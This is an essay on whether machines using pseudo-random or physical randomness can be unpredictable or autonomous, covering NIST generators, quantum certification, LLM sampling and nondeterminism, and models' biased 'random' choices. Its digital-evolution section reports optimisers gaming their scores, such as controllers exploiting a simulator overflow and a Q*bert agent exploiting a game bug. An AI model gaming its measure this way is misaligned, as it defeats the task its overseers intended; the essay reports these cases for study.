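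The tests must be restricted to efficient ones because a tester with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ seeds. If the output is twice as long as the seed, at most one string in 2ⁿ can come from the generator, so this tester would almost never be wrong. No one has proved that any generator meets the standard. Doing so would also prove that P differs from NP, a major open problem in mathematics. Blum and Micali's generator relies on the assumption that the discrete logarithm, a problem in number theory, is hard to solve.

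### NIST's deterministic and non-deterministic generators

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies a practical version of this standard in its SP 800-90 series, which covers generators for cryptography. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, completed the series. They consider an adversary who can do 2ʷ computations and receives a sequence either from an ideal random source or from a generator with a security strength of s bits, where s is at least w. The adversary's chance of naming the right source should be no better than

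1/2 + 2^(w − s − 1) + ε

where NIST limits ε to at most 2⁻³².

A simple attack gives the middle term. Suppose the generator has 2ˢ possible internal states and the adversary tries 2ʷ of them. If one reproduces the sequence, he answers "generator"; otherwise he answers "ideal". He is practically always right about the ideal source, and right about the generator with probability 2^(w − s). If the two sources are equally likely, his overall chance of being right is ½ + ½ × 2^(w − s), which is NIST's formula without the ε. With s = 128 and w = 80, the middle term is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. When w equals s, it is ½ and the adversary is certain to be right.

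NIST defines a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG) as one that applies a deterministic algorithm to seed material. It needs a source of randomness at the start but may have none afterwards. NIST's online glossary defines a non-deterministic random bit generator as one that always has access to an entropy source and, when it works properly, produces bits with full entropy. NIST also calls this a true random number generator, so "non-deterministic" here means random.

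Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to guess. NIST uses min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a turn by the 70/30 robot has about 0.51 bits, because an observer who always guesses left is right 70 per cent of the time. Full entropy means one bit, or very nearly one bit, of entropy per bit of output. A DRBG with a 256-bit seed can produce a million bits of output, but that output has at most 256 bits of entropy, because only 2²⁵⁶ different outputs are possible.

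The two kinds of generator are less separate in practice than their names suggest, since every construction in the 2025 document contains a DRBG. One version of the non-deterministic generator combines the DRBG's output bit by bit with fresh output from an entropy source, and the other keeps reseeding the DRBG. The entropy may come from thermal noise, timing jitter or radioactive decay, and for some constructions from system data or a user's mouse movements, which NIST considers less reliable. NIST's glossary defines randomness as the unpredictability of a string of bits, and NIST does not address whether the underlying physics is indeterministic. The unpredictability of an entropy source's output depends on the quality of the source, while that of a DRBG's output depends on whether an adversary can break the algorithm.

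A thief who copies the robot's memory can run its DRBG forward and learn the numbers it will use, until the robot reseeds with enough fresh entropy. NIST calls this protection *prediction resistance*. According to a conference announcement, ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), NIST was still revising the part of the series that specifies the DRBG algorithms in April 2026, so that part may soon change.

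### Fink's argument for true randomness

Fink argued in 2019 that PRNGs are inadequate for what he calls non-deterministic autonomy, which he lists true randomness as a characteristic of. By "non-deterministic" he means something close to open-ended, in that the system keeps producing behaviour its designers could not have listed. He reasons that a pseudo-random sequence is periodic, generated by an algorithm and reproducible by anyone with the seed, so nothing unexpected can come of it. He proposes taking random numbers from radioactive decay or quantum devices instead.

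Fink describes PRNGs correctly, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a reproducible event need not be foreseeable. Suppose the robot uses a PRNG with a known seed, and on Monday it wedges itself between a trolley and the lift door in a way nobody had imagined. An engineer who saved the seed and the sensor readings can reproduce the event on Tuesday. She could not have predicted it on Sunday, because she did not yet have Monday's sensor readings. Even with them, she would have had to run the program to find out what the robot would do.

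Physical random numbers are also reproducible once somebody has recorded them. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits generated from electronic noise. A robot that uses the book's digits to choose its turns is using physical randomness, but anyone who has a copy and knows which page the robot is on can predict those turns.

The generator's period is seldom a practical limit, since a 256-bit state can give a period far longer than the life of any machine. Even if the numbers did repeat, the robot would meet different people and obstacles the second time, so its behaviour need not repeat.

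Yao's standard provides a stronger reply. Suppose the robot does a particular unexpected thing in one run out of a hundred with true random numbers, but almost never with a PRNG. Someone could then tell the two sources apart by feeding their numbers into a simulation of the robot and its building and checking for that behaviour. This efficient test would have an advantage of about 0.01, which is impossible against a generator that meets the standard. So a robot with such a generator and a randomly chosen seed must do the unexpected thing about as often as a robot with a Geiger counter. This holds for any behaviour that a simulation of reasonable length can reproduce and a program can recognise, assuming such generators exist, which is unproven.

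Part of Fink's argument is correct. An observer with the seed, the program, all the inputs and unlimited computing power could predict everything the PRNG robot does. On the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, even this observer could not predict everything done by a robot that uses quantum measurements. If autonomy has to be unforeseeable to such an observer, it does require physical randomness. But that seems a strange requirement, because no actual designer is in that position, and physical randomness adds nothing to what the robot can do. A robot that uses a Geiger counter to choose between left and right has the same two options as one that uses a PRNG.

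### Surprises from digital evolution

Digital evolution programs start with a population of candidate designs, make copies with random changes, keep the copies that score best on some measure, and repeat this over many generations. Researchers have often got unexpected results from these programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such results.

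In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. At first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling from a height gave them a high speed. Some somersaulted to go further.

Another team looked for ways a damaged six-legged robot could still walk. Their program searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed it would find nothing for the case where no foot touched the ground, but it found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

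Other surprises came from software faults. Robert Feldt, who was evolving a system to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier, got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The evolved controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, which the simulator recorded as zero, so the landings appeared perfectly gentle. A University of Freiburg team's program for the video game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that earned points almost without limit by triggering a bug that developers of a version of the game had not known about. The program scored nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000.

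The accounts of these runs omit the source of the random numbers. It was most likely a PRNG, since such software usually uses one. Researchers sometimes rely on a PRNG's reproducibility. In 2017, for example, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used a method from the same family as the Freiburg team's to train programs to play Atari games. Their computers did not need to exchange long lists of random numbers, because each could regenerate the others' from shared seeds.

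The surprises would count against Fink even if some of the runs had used physical randomness. If an experimenter had recorded the random numbers and rerun the program with them, the same tall creatures would have fallen over. The scoring rules and the simulators made the surprises possible, and the random changes only helped the search find them. Lehman and colleagues explain the surprises without referring to the source of the random numbers. They point out that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them.

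One of their cases does depend on physics. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a real, reconfigurable chip to tell two frequencies apart. The final circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it performed worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the rest. It relied on some electromagnetic effect that a human designer would have been unlikely to think of. The surprise came from the chip's physical properties and would not have required a physical source of random numbers.

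These accounts do not show how common such surprises are, because the editors chose them from about 90 submissions for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues also define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience, so a more careful experimenter might have foreseen some of the results. But a single case is enough to refute Fink's claim that nothing unexpected can come from a pseudo-random sequence.

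### What random machines can compute

In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro examined whether true randomness lets a machine solve problems that no deterministic machine can. They took a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and attached a device that produces a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. They proved that if p is a number that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, such as ½ or 0.7, the random machine can compute only functions that a deterministic machine can also compute.

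When the random machine gives the right answer with a probability of more than ½, a deterministic machine can find that answer too. It works through every possible sequence of tosses, starting with the shortest, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each answer. Once the total for one answer exceeds ½, that answer must be the right one.

The deterministic machine may need far more time, since even ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. The theorem therefore does not settle whether randomness makes some problems faster to solve. The assumption about p also matters, because if p were a number that no program can calculate, the random machine could estimate it ever more closely by counting 1s, and so obtain digits that no deterministic machine can compute. The extra power would then come from the value of p built into the device.

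Unlike a PRNG, a physical source can produce an endless sequence that no program generates. Fair coin tosses continued forever do so with probability 1, because there are too few programs to cover all the possible sequences. But nobody can choose which sequence to get, so this doesn't help with any task that has a definite answer. If the delivery robot's route planner gets its random numbers from a Geiger counter, it still can't solve problems that are beyond every deterministic planner.

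### Certified quantum randomness

Someone who does need physical randomness may find it hard to verify. Statistical tests can catch a bad source, but a good PRNG passes them, and as far as anyone knows, the digits of π that Turing mentioned pass them too. A dishonest supplier could sell the robot's owner a "quantum" box that contains a PRNG and keep a copy of the seed. Physicists have developed ways to certify randomness without trusting the supplier, but all of them require other assumptions.

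In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) sent randomly generated quantum circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer, which had to return a 56-bit string for each one within about 2.2 seconds on average. An ideal quantum computer running such a circuit returns some strings more often than others. The researchers calculated these probabilities on supercomputers for 1,522 of the 30,010 circuits and checked whether the returned strings tended to be likely ones. Their score is about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and about 0 for strings unrelated to the circuit. The machine scored 0.32, above the 0.3 threshold they had set beforehand.

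The time limit was meant to stop the supplier from faking the strings with a conventional computer. The supercomputer Frontier, then the most powerful in the world, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly. In 2.2 seconds it could have run only a rough simulation, with an expected score of about 0.02. The researchers concluded that many of the strings must have come from a quantum computer, and certified 71,313 bits of entropy in about 1.7 million returned bits.

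The certificate holds only against a cheat who either runs a circuit honestly on a quantum computer or simulates it with the best known methods and limited computing power. It also assumes that there is no practical shortcut for faking the score. Liu and colleagues generated the test circuits with a PRNG from a small random seed, so their certificate of physical randomness depends partly on pseudo-randomness.

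Other groups use Bell tests, which require no assumptions about computing power. Two separated devices each receive a randomly chosen setting and return a result, and the experimenters look for correlations that Bell's theorem rules out for preset values. If those correlations appear and no signal could have passed between the devices in time, the results were not fixed beforehand. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*, by Kavuri and colleagues, describes a public service that broadcasts random numbers generated this way. In its first 40 days, the service completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published 512 certified bits each time. Outsiders can check every step, according to ICREA (2025), a Catalan research institution. The guarantee assumes that nothing travels faster than light.

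One problem with a Bell test is that it needs random settings to begin with. In *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally that these settings can come from an imperfect source. They turned the source's flawed random numbers into nearly perfect ones, which is impossible in classical physics, and did not have to trust the inner workings of their quantum devices. PostQuantum, a specialist website, reports that the experiment took about nine hours and 1.34 billion trials, and converted about 5.4 billion low-quality bits into 45,025,658 certified ones, with a failure probability of 10⁻¹².

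The method cannot certify randomness unless the original source is already at least partly random. If the same past causes had fixed both the settings and the results, a Bell test could not detect this.

### Who holds the seed?

Whether the PRNG robot counts as random depends on who is observing it and why. It counts as random for an observer who has neither the seed nor the computing power to recover it, but not for one who has the seed.

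Suppose the robot carries medicines through a hospital and uses a cryptographic generator with a secret 256-bit seed to turn left 70 per cent of the time. A thief who wants to intercept it can't search 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so his best option is to wait in the left corridor, which works 70 per cent of the time. The robot is stochastic for his purposes. The hospital's engineer has the seed in a log, so when the robot blocks the lift, she can treat it as deterministic and replay the run to look for the fault. If the thief gets the log, the robot becomes deterministic for him too.

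Physical randomness would protect the hospital if the thief stole a seed, but not if he obtained the random numbers themselves. If the robot chose its turns using bits from the public quantum service, nobody could predict those turns before the broadcast. A minute later, the thief could look up the same bits and, if he knew how the robot used them, wait in the right corridor.

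## Does randomness that comes from learning count?

So far, a programmer has written the delivery robot's rule. Many machines instead learn their policy from examples or by trial and error, and people often describe their behaviour as random because nobody wrote the policy down. Learning can produce a robot that turns left 70 per cent of the time, but the robot learns only the probability. It still needs a source of random numbers, such as a PRNG, to choose which way to turn each time.

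### Three places where chance enters

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A program then runs the network on examples in a shuffled order and adjusts the weights slightly after each group. If the two corridors are about equally good, an engineer who trains two robots on the same data with different random seeds may get one that always turns left and one that always turns right.

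This chance ends when she freezes the weights. They are then as fixed as a programmer's rule, and both robots pass the replay test. A buyer who doesn't know which robot is in the box may reasonably give left a probability of ½, but that probability reflects only the buyer's lack of knowledge.

Learning does not require chance. In one case study, Ostwald and colleagues model how people find out which of two options pays off more often, and the learning agents in their model are fully deterministic.

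The second place randomness can enter is the policy. A trained network may give one action for each situation or a probability for each action. The third is run time, when a sampler draws an action from those probabilities and the hardware may add some variation.

| Where chance enters | With frozen weights | With frozen weights and a fixed seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training (starting weights, order of examples) | No chance left | No chance left |
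| Policy (probabilities over actions) | Same probabilities in the same situation | Same probabilities in the same situation |
| Sampler | Draws vary | Draws repeat exactly |
| Hardware | Results may vary | Results may vary |

Freezing the weights and fixing the seed therefore leaves only the hardware as a possible source of variation, unless the sampler uses physical noise, which has no seed to fix. The policy still contains probabilities, but the network calculates the same ones every time for the same input, so they are not a source of chance.

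### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the robot's planner is a language model, and at the junction its network gives "left" a score of 2, "right" a score of 1 and "wait" a score of 0. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, and T is the *temperature*, a number the operator chooses. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The formula is undefined at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero, but as T approaches 0, the probability of the top candidate approaches 1. Engineers therefore use "temperature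 0" to mean always choosing the top candidate, which they also call greedy decoding.

The sampler then draws a number w between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, it picks "left" if w is below 0.67, "right" if w is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "wait" otherwise. If w is 0.80, the robot goes right. At temperature 0.5, the cutoff for "left" is 0.87, so the robot goes left with the same w. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

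Operators can also remove unlikely candidates before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps candidates in order of probability, from the highest down, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, "left" and "right" together reach 0.91, so the sampler drops "wait" and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27.

The network maps a text to a probability distribution, and a separate generator draws from that distribution. Saying that "the model is random" conflates these two steps. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, write the whole process as a function of the prompt, the temperature and a random seed, which has the same form as the rewriting s' = f(s, u, w).

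Researchers can study a model's learned probabilities without sampling from them. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 lines of language models for a random whole number from 1 to N and calculated the probability of each answer without drawing any. For each number, he multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops. The last factor is necessary because a model that writes "1" may be about to write "17". At N = 30, one model, gemma-3-4b-it, gave 17 a probability of 0.9996 when its reply was made to begin with "Answer: ". Even a perfect sampler at temperature 1 would pick another number only about four times in 10,000.

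### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Commercial servers often give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, in which the sampler makes no random draws. The variation starts with how computers store numbers. The usual floating-point format keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and rounds after each step. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

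Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which split such additions among many cores. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejected the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The company uses "nondeterminism" to mean only that results vary between runs. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. Kernels are the programs that do the arithmetic when a language model produces text, and their results normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

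A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and a kernel may divide up its sums differently for small and large batches. Each way of dividing them gives a perfectly repeatable result, but the results differ slightly. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

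A tiny change in the scores matters only when two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Ansari compared greedy answers from the same models on two machines with different hardware and number formats, and the machines agreed in 117 of 125 cases. When they disagreed, each machine sometimes put all its probability on a different number. Near-ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long answer. If one token in 1,000 were close enough to flip, about 63 per cent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one flip, and everything after it could differ.

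Whether such a server is deterministic again depends on where we draw its boundary. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server gives the same outputs if all users send exactly the same requests. An engineer who could reproduce the whole batch could therefore replay one user's answer. That user sees only her own prompt, so for her the server is closer to nondeterministic than stochastic. She can list the answers she has received, but how often each appears on a quiet night may not predict how often it appears on a busy morning.

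The company fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest operation to fix was attention, which relates each new token to the earlier ones. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four parts of 250 to occupy four groups of cores. The new kernel always uses parts of 256, so it makes three of these and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 with the new ones, or 42 after an improvement to attention.

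The variation also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives rewards and adjusts its weights. If the software that produces the answers rounds differently from the software that adjusts the weights, the two in effect use slightly different policies. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference, but training ran smoothly when the two calculations matched bit for bit.

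Other developers soon adopted the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used server program. Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the slowdown it causes. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests, but only about 415 once a new request required determinism, because the slower kernels then had to process the entire batch. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads the batch so that its shape never changes. This works because most of these kernels give a token the same result regardless of its position in a batch of a given shape.

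Fixing the kernels isn't always enough. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the rest of the server decides which tokens to process together and which earlier results to reuse, and an invariant kernel can't compensate for a different input. *DiFR* (2025) adds that the fix works only if the model, program and type of device stay the same. It also describes how other users can affect a result through more than rounding. Some models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and because each sub-network has limited capacity, other people's requests can affect which ones process a given token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and change how often the answer is right.

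### When is it useful to learn to randomise?

For many problems, a learning machine gains nothing from a random policy. A standard theorem about Markov decision processes states that at least one best policy is deterministic, even if the world itself is random, when these conditions hold: (1) there are finitely many states and actions; (2) the machine always observes the full state; (3) the rewards and the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and these odds don't change over time; and (4) the machine's only aim is to maximise its expected total reward, with future rewards discounted by a constant factor below 1.

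The reason is that choosing randomly between actions can't score higher on average than always taking the best one. Suppose turning left at the junction is worth 10 points, counting everything likely to follow, and turning right is worth 8. The 70/30 robot gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 on average, while the always-left robot gets 10. If both turns were worth 10, mixing them would make no difference.

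Mixing can help when one of the conditions fails. Suppose the hospital allows at most 70 per cent of trips through the left corridor, to keep the ward there quiet. A robot that always goes left would break this rule. If the robot can't remember its earlier trips, the 70/30 policy is the best it can do.

Hidden information can have a similar effect. Suppose the delivery point lies between two junctions that look identical to the robot's camera. The robot must turn right at one and left at the other, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end and back to the same junction. A robot without memory has to follow the same rule at both, so if it always turns left, it gets stuck forever at one of them. If it tosses a coin, it gets through each junction in two attempts on average. But a robot that remembers its last turn can try the other direction, so it needs at most two attempts. A machine can also keep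 track of how probable each hidden state is, given everything it has observed. If it treats that list of probabilities as its state, the problem becomes fully observed again and a deterministic policy is as good as any, so in problems without an opponent, randomness mainly makes up for missing memory.

But an opponent may try to anticipate the machine. In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities with which a player chooses rock, paper and scissors, with a win worth 1 point and a loss −1. An opponent who knows these probabilities gains r − s per game on average by playing paper, s − p by playing rock, and p − r by playing scissors. These three gains add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are each ⅓. A player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 points a game to an opponent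 who always plays paper, and a player who always chooses rock loses every game to that opponent.

The equal mix averages zero against any opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, a player who noticed the pattern could instead win every game with paper. Mixing helps only because the opponent might otherwise predict the next move, so a PRNG is enough if the opponent can't learn its seed. The hospital robot faces the same problem with the medicine thief, and a 50/50 policy would cut his success rate from 70 to 50 per cent.

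### Can a language model make a fair choice when asked?

A machine that learns from many rounds of such a game may arrive at the right mix, and a sampler can then carry it out. A language model's sampler draws tokens rather than actions, so the model must also give the tokens the probabilities that its chosen policy requires. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether models can do this, and most results were poor.

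Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect. They told the models that an attacker would adapt to their choices and that each server should be equally likely to be chosen. An attacker who hits the least-guarded server would succeed 75 per cent of the time against a uniform patrol, but between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time against the models' choices over 1,024 separate calls. The 99.9 per cent figure means that one server was inspected about once in all 1,024 calls.

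The models Gu and colleagues tested had biases from several sources. When told to answer without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B returned 42 every time it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Some biases varied with a word's position in the list. Asked to choose from left, right, up, down and fire, the models tended to prefer "up", but they favoured "left" and "right" when the list began with up and down. Changing the temperature and other sampler settings did not remove the biases.

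Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to sample from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. One of these was the draw the 70/30 robot needs, a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. Ten models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other passed only on the 70/30 draw. On that draw, five models missed the target frequency by about 0.32, roughly the error they would have made by answering 1 every time. The same weakness appeared in ordinary tasks. When told to spread the correct answers to medical multiple-choice questions evenly over A, B, C and D, GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6 per cent of them at C and 4.5 per cent at A. When told to vary the colour of a coat evenly among seven colours, Llama 3.3 chose green 96 per cent of the time.

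Models did somewhat better when Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 numbers in one reply, though the median model still passed on only 7 per cent of the distributions. In a single reply, a model can use its earlier numbers to even out the totals. The result may have the right frequencies and still be predictable enough for an opponent at rock-paper-scissors to exploit. For example, Gu and colleagues found replies in which the digits repeated every ten places, and a model with access to its earlier choices tended to avoid the latest ones.

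A test with 1,000 draws can catch quite small biases, so a model may fail it because of a bias too small to matter in practice. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) used a more lenient test. It set 448 problems, such as giving a possible number of faulty parts in an inspection, and collected 100 answers to each. A model failed a problem only if a correct source would produce such a large mismatch less than once in 10,000 times. No model passed on more than 40 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5 per cent, while a much smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, passed on nearly 18 per cent. Reasoning was switched off in these runs, and switching it on helped only somewhat. Newer models may do better, but these figures give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

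Much of the bias seems to arise late in training, when developers tune a text-predicting base model to follow instructions. Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned versions by measuring the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution over the numbers 1 to 30 uniform. Tuning increased this share in all 15 pairs. For gemma-3-4b it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible. Top-p sampling at 0.95 typically shifted only about 0.035 of the probability, so most of the unevenness comes from the network and very little from the sampler.

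After tuning, the most common choice differed between models. Qwen3-1.7B's was 17 before tuning and 15 afterwards, when it chose 15 with a probability of 0.993. Unlike the base models, the tuned models avoided round numbers. They also almost never chose 1 or N. For numbers from 1 to 10, their most common choice was usually 7, as it is for people. In four surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit.

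The theorem about deterministic policies may help explain the concentration, although none of these experiments tests that explanation. If tuning rewards each answer separately, a model that always gives its highest-scoring answer scores at least as well as one that varies its answers. "Pick a random number" is an unusual request because you can't tell from a single answer whether the model has complied.

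### Can a network supply its own randomness?

Models are much better at choosing randomly when the prompt includes a random number. Gu and colleagues gave models a number between 0 and 1 and asked for a colour from a list of seven. Given 0.639, one model multiplied it by 7, got about 4.5, rounded down and took item 4, counting from zero, which was purple. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights passed a test of uniform choice this way. Given the code of a PRNG and a seed, the 8-billion-weight version worked out the correct digit 97.5 per cent of the time. But when the models had to make up the seed themselves, the biases returned.

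Even a model that can run code may get the same number repeatedly. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run a short program for each choice. The programs called a standard random-number function without setting a seed, and the results hardly varied. The researchers suspect that the environment started each run from the same fixed seed. When they told the models to seed the generator from the clock, the problem largely disappeared, provided the model followed the instruction.

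Misaki and Akiba avoid the need for an external number by prompting the model to write a random string and then use it to make the choice. Suppose the robot's planner writes "kq7". The standard character codes are 107, 113 and 55, which add up to 275 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean left, the robot goes left. With "kq9", the sum is 277 and the remainder is 7, so the robot goes right.

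The method works even if the string is not very random, because biases shrink when the characters are added together. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that the sum of ten such codes is odd differs from ½ by only about 0.00005. When Misaki and Akiba asked the model DeepSeek-R1 for a 30/70 choice, the method reduced its average error, by their measure, from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as a PRNG's 0.0019. They also tested the method at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that had access to all earlier moves. A model that chose its moves without special instructions lost consistently, and one told to choose randomly also did badly. With the string method, the model's average score stayed close to zero, the value that the equal mix guarantees.

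The randomness in these strings still comes from the sampler, which draws each token. The prompt lets the model combine many of these small random draws into one fair choice. In all these cases, learning sets the probabilities and may teach the model how to use a random number, but the randomness comes from outside the learned weights.

Another of Misaki and Akiba's experiments seems to count against this conclusion. They set the temperature to 0, which removes the sampler's random draws, and had a 32-billion-weight model write 100 strings in sequence. The longer they made the model reason, the more complex the strings became, as measured partly by how little a standard program could compress them. They concluded that a model can produce high-entropy strings by reasoning alone. If that is right, a network can learn to act as a PRNG. Training might also provide the seed, since the trained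 weights could keep some secret trace of the random initial weights. A thief who had seen neither the weights nor the robot's inputs might then be unable to predict the robot's turns.

However, a string that compresses poorly may contain no fresh randomness, because an ordinary compression program can't find the short rule behind a good PRNG's output. As with NIST's generators, the output of a deterministic calculation can't have more entropy than its seed and inputs. The 100 strings presumably differed because the model wrote them one after another. If 100 copies of the model received the same first request at temperature 0, they would all write the same string, apart from any rounding differences.

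So a network could learn to be a generator and hold the seed in its weights, but the seed would have come from the random draws at the start of training. This may be all the randomness the robot needs against the thief, but two robots with the same weights and inputs would still take the same corridor.

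## Can a deterministic machine be autonomous?

Most engineering definitions allow a deterministic machine to be autonomous. The always-left robot is autonomous in the weak sense because it can make its rounds without anyone's help. But some authors define "autonomous" or "free" to require randomness, and under those definitions a deterministic robot cannot qualify, however well it operates alone.

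### Several goals and a choice between them

Most people would call a dog autonomous but not a chess computer, even though a dog can't play chess. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) rejected the obvious explanation, that the dog is unpredictable. On what they call the standard scientific view, a dog obeys the laws of physics just as a computer does, so its behaviour is deterministic in principle. Quantum events are an exception, but scientists generally assume they don't matter at the scale of animals and computers. Chaotic systems can be unpredictable but are still deterministic. If dogs are both autonomous and deterministic, something other than determinism must separate them from chess computers.

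Covrigaru and Lindsay thought the difference lay in goals. They defined a goal as a pair consisting of the system's current state and a set of final states it has not yet reached. For the delivery robot, the current state might be "at the junction with a parcel", and the final states would be all those in which the parcel is in the right room.

Covrigaru and Lindsay think a system's autonomy doesn't depend on where its goals come from, although people often say that autonomous entities create their own. A *built-in* goal exists when the system starts, and an *acquired* goal arrives later. An *endogenous* goal arises inside the system, through learning or problem-solving, while an *exogenous* goal comes ready-made from a designer or a command. The Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a program, yet most people would not call it autonomous. A program that generated goals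 at random from a preset range would have endogenous goals, but Covrigaru and Lindsay don't think these would make it autonomous either.

They also argue that a deterministic system can't have truly new goals. It can adopt a goal from outside or construct a subgoal for a goal it already has, so its initial structure determines, directly or indirectly, every goal it will have. They don't regard this as a problem, because a goal can be someone's own without being new. A person who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if she already had both options in mind.

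To be autonomous, a system needs several top-level goals, meaning goals that do not merely serve some other goal. A chess program has many subgoals but only one top-level goal, to win, so it has what Covrigaru and Lindsay call "a one-track mind". Some of the goals should also be *homeostatic*, meaning that they are never finished. A child told to do the dishes is done when the sink is empty, but a maid who must keep clean dishes in the cupboards has to start again whenever the clean ones run out.

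A delivery robot with a single errand is in the same position as the chess program. Suppose it also has to keep its battery above 20 per cent, and the charger is in the right-hand corridor. Its rule is to go right when the battery is low and left otherwise. The robot now selects between two independent goals, one of them homeostatic, and it still passes every replay test. It would not rank high on Covrigaru and Lindsay's ten criteria, most of which are matters of degree. The criteria include surviving in a varied environment, attending selectively to stimuli and needing no further programming, and none of the ten requires chance.

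Unix is a harder case for Covrigaru and Lindsay than they allow. It decides which of several users' programs to run next, and those programs need not serve a common goal, so it seems to select among top-level goals. They could reply that the goals belong to the users, but that would mean the source of a goal matters after all.

They admit that autonomy depends partly on the observer. To call something autonomous, we have to think of it as an agent with goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*. A porter may see a robot that looks after itself, while the engineer who wrote its rule sees little more than a moving thermostat. The porter and the engineer can disagree about this and still agree on whether the robot is deterministic.

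### Definitions without determinism

In control engineering, *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals by itself, whichever of the uncertainties it meets. For a car's cruise control, the goal is to hold a steady speed, and the uncertainties include slopes, gusts of wind and an ageing engine. If there were no uncertainties, an engineer could program every action in advance.

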